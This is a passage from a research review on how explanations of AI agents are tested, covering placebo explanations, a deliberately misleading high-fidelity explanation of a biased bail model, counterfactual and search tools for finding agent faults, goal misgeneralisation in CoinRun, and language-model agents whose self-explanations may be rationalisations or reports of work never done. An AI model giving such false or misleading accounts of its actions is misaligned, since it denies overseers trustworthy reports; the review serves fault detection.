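Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. Even these could be due to chance, because about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual threshold if none of the methods worked. With margins of error of around 8 to 13 points, the study may also have missed gains from the other methods. Participants studied the forward test's examples twice, so some of any gain may have come from practice. A group that restudied the examples without explanations would have shown how much.

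One failure shows why an accurate explanation may not help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation was one word, "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word and two others, so the explanation no longer applied and participants had no way to tell what the network would do. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this case were correct.

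Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite received the highest ratings overall, although Composite produced no clear gain. Prototype received the lowest rating of the five methods on the income data, but it was the only one with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people predicted better when they had rated an explanation highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for income. These ranges allow for a small positive link, but a designer who chose explanations by their ratings would have little reason to expect better predictions.

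### Feeling that one understands

One reason for this mismatch is that people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote out how four of these things worked, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores than they had at first.

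Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A nurse who loads the robot and enters a destination every day could easily feel she knows how it chooses a route. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily look up or get from an AI for something they already know.

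Explanations of AI systems can produce the same illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially non-experts, thought they understood a system after seeing explanations of individual outputs that were insufficient for understanding it. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test. Researchers who only collect ratings before any test will therefore tend to record the illusion.

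### Explanations with nothing in them

Some explanations persuade people just by sounding like explanations. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a library photocopier. When the favour was small (five pages), 60% of people agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone at a photocopier.

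*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

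People who got placebo explanations and people who got real ones gave similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than those from people who got no explanation. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four of ten people in each explanation group chose it, compared with none of the ten who got no explanation. But the placebo text also included a promise that the recommendation would give the best result, and this promise may have persuaded people more than the empty reason did.

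A larger experiment by Shymanski and colleagues measured both satisfaction and learning. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also saw a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another group saw an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

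| Practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 years |
| Informative explanations | 2.52 years |

The informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group and earned larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. But the two groups that saw explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, within the half-point margin the researchers had set on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction also barely correlated with their errors. People who did well tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had seen, so the helpfulness ratings may partly reflect how well the test went.

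This is good evidence that satisfaction can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one, although it concerns learning a task rather than predicting an agent. But placebos don't always work, and in this experiment they didn't make people more satisfied with the practice than having no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues even found the opposite of a placebo effect. When people had to judge whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, fewer followed the AI if it gave bogus explanations than if it gave none.

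### Explanation as a sign of competence

An explanation can also raise trust because people assume a system that can explain itself must be good at its job. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether the fat in a plate of food exceeded a certain percentage. Those who saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation rated their trust in it 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for those who saw only the recommendation. In a follow-up, one participant reasoned that if the AI could recognise steak, it probably knew more about the fat in steak than she did. Recognising an ingredient is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't show that the system can estimate fat.

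The same habit can make people trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or didn't. People underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations looked weak, regardless of how accurate it had been when they used it. They seem to have judged the classifier by whether its reasons resembled their own, but a system can be accurate for reasons that look strange to people.

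### When the test misleads the researcher

Buçinca and colleagues compared the fat-judging task with a proxy task, a simpler stand-in that researchers use to evaluate explanations. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the fat-judging task, 102 people judged the food themselves, most with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

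| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred in the real task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed in the real task, where they preferred and trusted the list more, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. The researchers suspect that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people doing the real task could skip the harder ones and accept the recommendation. Explanations still raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74%.

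This is a problem for simulation tests, because someone who can predict an agent's behavior when told to concentrate may not bother when busy. It is less of a problem for agents that act on their own. When the nurse decides whether to send the robot with a blood sample, predicting how it will cope is part of her real task. A good test would still have to give her other work at the same time.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by replacing human participants with language models, which are much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong in half the cases, so a model that always gave the true label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They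 apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, which left little room for explanations to improve their predictions.

Hiding the category names created another problem, because a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which category then scored higher than every real method tested. Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases where the classifier is wrong, adding a fake explanation like this one as a baseline, and trying several language models.

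### Explanations that match the behaviour and still mislead

A researcher might hope to rule out bad explanations by checking that they match the system's outputs. Explanation researchers call this match fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as

*fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(E(x), B(x))]*

where *B(x)* is the system's output for input *x*, *E(x)* is the output that the explanation implies, and *ℓ* is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The outer *E[…]* means the average over the inputs the system normally receives.

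They prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. This can happen when the features a system uses are closely related to others it doesn't use. Suppose the hospital robot turns back whenever it sees a red line on the ground. On its current floor, there is a red line at the entrance to every isolation ward and nowhere else. The explanation "I stay out of isolation wards" then matches everything the robot does. The nurse could score 100% on a simulation test set on that floor, but the robot would drive into an isolation ward that had no red line.

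To test the effect on trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a system for bail decisions that used race and gender. Their algorithm searched for an explanation that closely matched the system's decisions, left out race and gender, and included features people would expect, such as previous jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system when they saw this explanation than when they saw the actual rules.

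The figure shows that a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is safe. It doesn't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people, because the researchers misled these experts on purpose. A better test of the robot would include places where red lines and isolation wards don't coincide.

### The case against explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, conclude from problems like these that the field needs to change direction. Their position paper, by about 50 researchers, concerns explanations that someone adds to a complex model after training in order to earn or calibrate users' trust. It attributes five false assumptions to the field:

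1. Trust always needs, or benefits from, explanations of how an algorithm works.
2. AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
3. People and AI systems both acquire knowledge largely by computing over data.
4. AI systems can form reliable knowledge without continuing checks by human experts.
5. Explanations calibrate users' trust.

The fifth claim is the most relevant here. If it means that explanations calibrate trust by themselves, the evidence against it is strong. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people handled an AI's mistakes best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. In another experiment, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that gave explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't prevent this drop, but showing that they made it worse would require a comparison with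 the same biased advice given without explanations.

The other assumptions are easier to drop. Someone can predict a robot's behavior by ascribing goals to it without assuming that it reasons like a person, as Dennett's account of the intentional stance makes clear.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that if a simple model explains a complex one imperfectly, a third model is needed to explain how the two are related, and so on without end. If the simple model explains the complex one perfectly, they argue, the complex model was never a black box. But an imperfect explanation can still be useful if someone has measured where it goes wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to a BDI agent whose explanation comes from the beliefs and goals that its program used to choose the action.

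They propose having experts test and certify AI systems instead of giving users explanations. They compare this with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. For agents built from language models, they recommend detailed logs and automatic enforcement of rules while the agent runs. These measures are sensible and don't depend on whether anyone finds an explanation satisfying. But a certificate for the delivery van would have to state that it is unreliable in fog, just as painkiller packaging lists when not to take the drug, and the supervisor would have to understand and remember the warning.

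### When an explanation makes mistakes cheaper to find

Satisfaction has some practical value, because people can't learn from an explanation they don't read. Buçinca and colleagues note that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues warn that too much detail can suppress a user's curiosity. Ratings are therefore a useful measure of whether people will tolerate an explanation, alongside a separate test of what they learn from it.

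Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

*p · L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is the cost of acting on its mistake and *c* is the cost of checking, assuming that a check always finds the mistake. If the nurse thinks the robot has a 10% chance of being wrong about the blocked corridor, and a mistake would cost her 30 minutes, checking is worth up to 3 minutes. She wouldn't spend 5 minutes walking to the corridor, but she would spend 10 seconds looking at a live picture of it.

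Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. For easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations, as in much earlier research. For harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more, and they put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easy to understand or the mazes were hard.

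This may explain why so many earlier studies found no benefit. A list of ingredients saves people little work, because adding up the fat or calories takes about as much effort as estimating them for the whole plate. The same reasoning suggests how a placebo could do harm. If a reassuring sentence lowers the nurse's estimate of *p* from 10% to 1%, checking seems worth only 18 seconds of her time, although the robot is no more reliable than before. The live picture lowers *c* instead and lets her judge the corridor for herself.

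A maze suits this approach unusually well because anyone can verify a route by tracing it. The nurse can check just as easily whether a corridor is blocked, but she can't tell from a picture whether the robot will get through the lobby at visiting time. The easiest way to check a claim about what an agent will do later may be to look at a record of how often it has done the same thing before.

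## Explanations that expose an agent's faults

A record of past trips helps the nurse only if the robot's faults have had a chance to appear in it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction from software engineering between a failure, which is a visible decision that isn't good enough, and a fault, which is the mistaken reasoning behind it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents, defines failure as an agent violating the user's expectations while doing a task for her. On either definition, an agent can have a fault for a long time without failing. The robot that turns back at red lines, for example, will do well until it comes to an isolation ward that has no red line.

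### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example in the hospital robot | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | It can't steer around a moving bed | Its success rate in repeated trials with moving beds |
| False belief about the world | Its map shows a door that builders have walled up | A comparison of its map with the building |
| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | It finds the laboratory by following people in white coats | Trips on which the white coats go somewhere else |
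| Rare trigger that changes its behaviour | It drives too fast when its battery is low and the lift is full | Trips with both conditions, compared with trips that have only one |
| Wrong goal, pursued competently | It has learned to reach the end of the corridor, where its training parcels always went | A parcel addressed to a room halfway along |

Several of these faults can produce the same failure. A robot that drives past the right ward may have an outdated map, which the nurse can correct, or it may be unable to stop in time and need more practice. If it has the wrong goal, it will drive past just as smoothly next time, and practice on the same route won't help.

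An explanation in terms of beliefs works well for the second fault, because anyone standing in front of the wall can see that "I believe this door is open" is false. But the robot's screen can't show anything about white coats unless the program that writes the explanation can detect that the network responds to them.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the rare trigger spoils 1 episode in 200. As with the glass door, a small sample will usually miss it. Clips from 20 randomly chosen episodes would leave it out about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90). The nurse would need 598 clips for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which is about five hours of viewing at half a minute each. HIGHLIGHTS may also leave the fault out if the agent rates the dangerous moment as ordinary.

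The calculation also assumes that she will recognise the fault when she sees it. This is doubtful for an agent that does the right thing for the wrong reason, because its behaviour looks the same as a sound agent's.

### Changing the picture until the agent acts differently

Users who can't find an agent's fault by watching its behavior may find it by seeing what would make the agent act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed a method for showing this in agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. The method generates a counterfactual state, which is a minimally changed version of the current state in which the agent would take a different action. In one example from Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at descending aliens, the agent moves left and shoots,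 but it would move right if one alien were removed from the picture.

The method works in three steps:

1. One network learns to compress each game image into a short code that leaves out whatever determines the agent's action. Another learns to rebuild the image from that code and the agent's action probabilities.
2. To explain a decision, the program starts from *z₀*, a compressed version of the agent's internal representation of the image. It looks for the nearest point *z* at which the agent would prefer *a′*, which means minimising *‖z − z₀‖²* subject to *a′* being the most probable action.
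3. The rebuilding network draws the image that goes with the new action probabilities, and the program highlights what has changed.

Olson and colleagues tested the images by asking 60 people who were not experts in machine learning to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own ship. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the normal one. The researchers had tried other kinds of blindness first, but these were too easy to spot or had no effect. For example, an agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half.

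Participants played the game for five minutes, watched each agent play a full game, and said which one they thought had a malfunction. They then looked at 20 explanations and ticked the objects that each agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their own ticks, they said again which agent they thought had the malfunction. For half the participants, the explanations were generated images. For the rest, they were real frames, which a program had picked from 25 million recorded ones as the most similar moments in which the agent acted differently.

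| Correctly picked the faulty agent | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| After watching the games | 57% | 63% |
| After the explanations | 90% | 47% |

Nobody in the group with generated images could name the fault after watching the games, but 60% could after seeing the explanations. In the generated images, aliens and bullets changed while the faulty agent's ship never moved. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the fault. The real frames were therefore less useful than the generated images, which were less realistic but changed fewer things.

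The task was easier than finding an unknown fault. Participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty, chose from four objects it might be blind to, and only had to notice which object stayed the same.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed images made with this method back to the agents. Only 17% to 28% of the images produced the intended action, so most were not counterfactual states. They think the images still exposed the blind agent because the method tends to leave irrelevant objects unchanged. Such an image can show that the agent ignores its ship, but it doesn't reliably show how an alien would have to move for the agent to choose a different action.

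Their own method borrows a technique that can turn photographs of horses into zebras. It groups images by the action the agent takes in response, then learns to turn a "move left" image into a "move right" image while changing as little as possible. Between 46% and 70% of its images led the agent to choose the intended action.

They then tested whether counterfactual images help people understand agents that have different priorities but no defect. Three Pac-Man agents had each learned to value something different: eating blue ghosts, eating power pills or avoiding ghosts. The 81 participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. On average, they correctly identified 0.8 of the three without counterfactual images, 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with the new method.

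But this didn't help them choose the right agent for a given aim, such as scoring points. Huber and colleagues suggest that participants also needed to know the game better. An aggressive agent can earn many points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. The new images didn't make participants more satisfied either, and those who saw Olson's images were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none.

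### Changes that the agent could actually reach

An altered image may show a situation that looks close to the present one but would take the agent a long time to reach, or that it could never reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose *a′*. They score each sequence by

*L = α · R + β · F + γ · S*

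*R* is the number of actions. *F* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions under its own policy. *S* is 1 minus the probability that it would choose *a′* on arrival, since the world may change on the way. The weights set how much each part counts, and the program searches for the sequence that keeps all three small.

A user study tested RACCER in a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls can grow back in its path. People who had studied RACCER's explanations correctly predicted the agent's actions in new situations 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for people who had studied explanations from Huber's method (*p* = 0.019). The analysis covered 121 people, but no group went without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much either method helped. When participants had to choose the better of two agents for a given goal,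 both groups did about as well as guessing.

RACCER favours situations that the agent is likely to bring about by itself. That makes its explanations more representative of normal behaviour, but less likely to show what happens when someone else changes the building.

*ACTER* (2024) applies a similar idea to failures that have already happened, by finding earlier actions that would have prevented a crash. In its user study, some participants saw which action to change and what to do instead, while others saw only the action to change. The fuller explanations made participants significantly more confident (*p* = 0.034) and received higher ratings. Extra confidence helps only people whose diagnosis is right. The researchers ran the study because earlier work on single predictions had found that counterfactual explanations can create false confidence.

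### Searching for a suspected trigger

A user who suspects a rare trigger doesn't need to wait for it to turn up in random clips. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a search tool for recordings of an agent. A domain expert first defines simple facts that a program can check in every frame, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". Users then combine these facts in a temporal logic, which is a formal language for describing the order of events:

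| Query | Clips that match |
|---|---|
| *F* behind | The car is behind another one at some point ("eventually") |
| *G* lane-1 | The car is in lane 1 throughout ("always") |
| *X* lane-1 | The car is in lane 1 in the second frame ("next") |
| lane-1 *U* behind | The car stays in lane 1 until it is behind another one ("until") |

Users can nest these operators. For example, *lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1)* describes a car that starts in lane 1, visits lane 4 and comes back. Ordinary users pick a start, an end and a condition in between from menus, without seeing the formulas. The menus allow 30,000 different queries about the simulated motorway.

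The program turns each query into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recording frame by frame and signals when a matching clip has ended. It then reads backwards to find where the clip began. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

Searching an archive of episodes makes rare faults easier to find. If a trigger occurs in 1 episode in 200, an archive of 2,000 episodes will contain about ten examples. Someone who watches twenty random clips will probably see none of them, but the right query will find them all.

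In a first study, 40 people without training in logic learned to use the tool in about ten minutes and then matched queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, they were right about 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most mistakes came from mixing up positions such as "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the condition in the middle.

In the second study, thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for what triggered a fault in an agent. The researchers had combined two policies so that the agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After practising on another agent, the students saw two videos of the fault, suggested possible triggers, and used their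 tool to check them.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the tools made no difference, a result at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur by chance about 32% of the time. This comparison is therefore almost no evidence that search helps with this task, though it is reasonable to expect that it would.

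How people reached their answers is more informative. After the two videos, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the correct trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Three of those four HIGHLIGHTS users then replaced it with a vaguer answer. They couldn't call up the cases that would have shown which guess was right, such as a car above another one in a different lane. One complained that even 100 videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute". Six ASQ-IT users revised their first guesses, and four of them improved their answers.

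ASQ-IT can find only behavior that is in the archive and that users can describe with the menus. The menus included the lanes and positions needed to describe this fault, but not speed and distance, which participants in the first study also wanted to ask about.

A search also has to start from a suspicion, and in this study the two videos provided one. The roboticists Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio choose clips by what they call interestingness elements, which could help people form that first suspicion. According to Olson and colleagues, this approach considers how frequent, uncertain, predictable or contradictory a situation is, and shows a series of situations that vary in one of these respects. A series that varies in frequency would include some rare situations. One that varies in uncertainty would probably leave out the robot's approach to a glass door, because the robot is certain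 that the way is clear.

### Asking the reviewer for a reason

People can also overlook a fault shown on their screen. The US Army developed the after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for AI agents as AAR/AI. In two exploratory studies, participants reported that AAR/AI helped them organise their thoughts. When they could see the agent's predictions, they were able to show that some were false.

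Khanna and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game in which two sides send troops along two lanes. The game paused twice to show part of the agent's search tree, which contained the actions it was considering, the reply it expected from the enemy, the situation it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning.

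The tree contained ten errors, all based on mistakes the agent had learned to make, though the researchers exaggerated some of them. In one, the agent predicted two new soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% after one action and 0.1% after an almost identical one.

Everyone predicted the agent's next move, watched it, wrote down what the agent had done, and then marked problems in the same tree. The AAR/AI group also had to write why they thought the agent had made its decision and what they would change, and answer similar questions about each problem they marked. They could label the problems, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

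| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched one of the errors | 18% | 12% |

For each of the ten errors, more people found it in the AAR/AI group than in the other group. Both groups had made predictions, so predicting can't explain the difference. The extra questions, the labels, the fixed order and the extra time the AAR/AI group spent may each have contributed. Within that group, people whose labels referred to the game, arithmetic or the agent's reasoning tended to find more errors than people who used labels such as "problem2".

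Even with this help, people missed more than three quarters of the errors on the researchers' list, and most of what they reported wasn't on it. Some of these other reports may have described real weaknesses, since participants had been told to report anything they considered a problem. Others clearly didn't describe faults, and participants labelled some of them that way themselves.

This method requires an agent with something to inspect, such as a search tree. The tree showed the agent's false beliefs about what would happen next, so a careful reader could check them against the rules of the game. A policy network that maps images directly to actions has no such tree.

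### Taking away the irrelevant cue

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a fault in agents that play Pong, a simple table-tennis game. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. Agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle when returning the ball. A heat map of what influences such an agent highlights the ball and both paddles, which looks to a viewer like sensible attention to everything that matters.

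Exposing the shortcut requires changing the game. In one variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but agents that rely on the opponent's paddle do worse.

Blüml and colleagues created more than 220 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the original. They tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse overall than on the original games. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and found that people adapted far better than the agents. This comparison matters because the agents' lower scores could otherwise mean that the variations were harder.

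A lower score shows that something the researchers changed affected the agent's performance. To find out which cue it was, they have to change one thing at a time, as they did with the paddle. For the hospital robot, someone could ask a few colleagues in white coats to walk to the canteen and see whether the robot follows them.

### When the agent wants the wrong thing

An agent with the wrong goal can be harder to catch than one that lacks skill, because it still acts competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game where it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

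The agent became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more damage when it pursues the wrong goal.

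To separate wrong goals from missing skills, they compare two accounts of a run *τ*:

*p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(τ | R) · P(R)*

*p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(τ | d) · P(d)*

The test compares the probability of the run if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, with its probability if the system is following a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. If the first probability is higher but the system earns little reward, it is pursuing a goal other than the intended one. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

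### Why a goal explanation can repeat the error

Now suppose someone writes a goal-driven explanation of the CoinRun agent from its behaviour in training. "It wants the coin" fits every run. As with the red lines, a simulation test limited to familiar situations wouldn't show that it is wrong. Two other explanations fit equally well:

| Situation | If it wants the coin | If it wants to go right | If it wants the end wall |
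|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin halfway along | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Depends on the coin | Runs on through the wall | Stays at the wall |

More training runs won't help the user decide which goal the agent has. Suppose she is 95% sure that it wants the coin and thinks there is a 5% chance that it wants to go right. Both goals make each training run equally likely, so by Bayes' rule she will still be 95% sure after a thousand runs. A language model that summarised the same runs would have the same problem, as would a program that inferred the reward from them.

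Moving the coin gives her real evidence. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would miss it 5% of the time through clumsiness, while one that wants to go right would miss it 80% of the time, because it sometimes runs into the coin by accident. After a single miss, her belief that the agent wants to go right rises from 5% to

*0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46*

After a second miss, it rises to 93%. Two well-chosen levels therefore tell her more than any number of ordinary ones.

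Moving the coin wouldn't show whether the agent wants to go right or wants to reach the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so "it wants to go right" is the better description.

The agent's value estimates pointed to a different goal from the one it pursued. This kind of agent has one network that picks actions and another that estimates future reward, which guides learning. The estimates were highest just before the wall and did not change noticeably when a coin was present. An explanation based on them would therefore have named the wall as the goal, even though the agent ran past it. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value can't act against its estimates in quite this way, but its Q-values can still be wrong about the world.

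Each test can distinguish only between the goals that someone thought to compare. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A tester who assumed the goal was "the line" might only have moved the line around the maze, and would not have learned that colour influenced the agent more than shape did.

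Variety helps during training too. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Similarly, the hospital robot's makers could send some of its practice parcels to rooms halfway along the corridor. They would still need to test it with other changes, such as a new floor or a different kind of parcel.

The explanation methods described earlier can miss this fault if they work only from ordinary behaviour. The coin is always at the end in CoinRun's original levels, so an image generator trained on them has no examples of a coin anywhere else. A search of recordings from those levels for "coin halfway along" would return nothing, but this is still useful because the user then knows which situation to set up next.

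### The cost of looking for faults

Most of the successes came from letting people compare situations that differed in one important respect, such as a picture with and without an alien, or a game with a moving and a frozen paddle. Such comparisons can disprove a suspicion. In AAR/AI, reviewers instead say what they would change, which makes them state their suspicions precisely enough for someone to check.

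These methods can also make people suspect sound agents. In the Space Invaders study, nine of the 30 people who saw real frames blamed the normal agent, both before and after the explanations. The share who couldn't tell which agent was faulty rose from 7% to 23%. In the Pong study of critical states, many people took control from an agent that didn't need help.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose a review flags 80% of faulty robots but also 20% of sound ones. If half of 100 robots are faulty, it flags 40 faulty robots and 10 sound ones, so 80% of the flagged robots are faulty. If only five of the 100 are faulty, it flags four of them and 19 sound ones, so only about 17% of the flagged robots are faulty. A hospital that withdrew every flagged robot would then lose 19 sound robots along with the four faulty ones.

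In most of the studies, as in the first case, participants knew there was a fault to find. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess* (Dodge, 2022) proposes measuring explanations by whether they expose a deliberate change to an agent. This is a much better test than asking whether people like the explanations, because the researchers know the right answer. To measure false alarms too, researchers would have to include unaltered agents and avoid telling participants how many were faulty.

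An alarm does less harm if the nurse treats it as a reason to test the robot again. If she suspects that the robot drives too fast when its battery is low and the lift is full, its makers can run ten trips under both conditions and ten under only one of them. If it speeds on nine of the first ten and none of the others, they have found the trigger and can keep the robot away from full lifts until they fix it. If it never speeds, she has good reason to keep using it, at least in those conditions.

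## Language-model agents that explain themselves

Suppose the hospital gives its robot a language model that plans its trips and talks to staff. If the nurse suspects that the robot drives too fast when the lift is full, she can ask it. The robot can tell her what it intends to do, show its reasoning, describe what it did and answer follow-up questions. A self-explanation is any account a language model gives in words of its own behaviour.

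These words are outputs of the model, just as its choice of route is. A BDI agent's program looks up the belief that triggered a plan, whereas a language model generates its explanation word by word, with no guarantee that the explanation draws on whatever produced the action. The explanation may be faithful, or it may be a rationalisation like those of the Frogger network, and the nurse can't tell which from its fluency.

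### Four kinds of statement

| Statement | Example from the robot | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | "I'll collect the sample, take the ramp and deliver it by noon." | See whether the plan would work and whether the robot follows it |
| Visible reasoning | "The lift is busy at eleven, so the ramp is quicker." | Send the robot when the lift is free and see whether it still takes the ramp |
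| After-the-fact account | "I took the ramp because the lift was busy." | Run the same test, and compare the account with the earlier reasoning |
| Report of work done | "I delivered the sample at 11:50." | Look for the sample in the laboratory |

Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. The robot may follow its plan exactly and arrive late because the plan was poor. It may also take the ramp for the reason it gives, then report a delivery it never made. Reports are usually the easiest to check, because someone can look for the sample in the laboratory. Reasons are harder to check, because that requires finding out what the robot would have done in a different situation.

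### Reports of work that never happened

People can spot a false report more easily if they know what the agent can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) searched conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free assistant based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for users' mistaken beliefs about what it could do. The assistant could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations.

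The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python, then reviewed the candidates. Of the 754 conversations in the final analysis, 450 contained a request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The table shows the four most common kinds, with users identified roughly by internet address.

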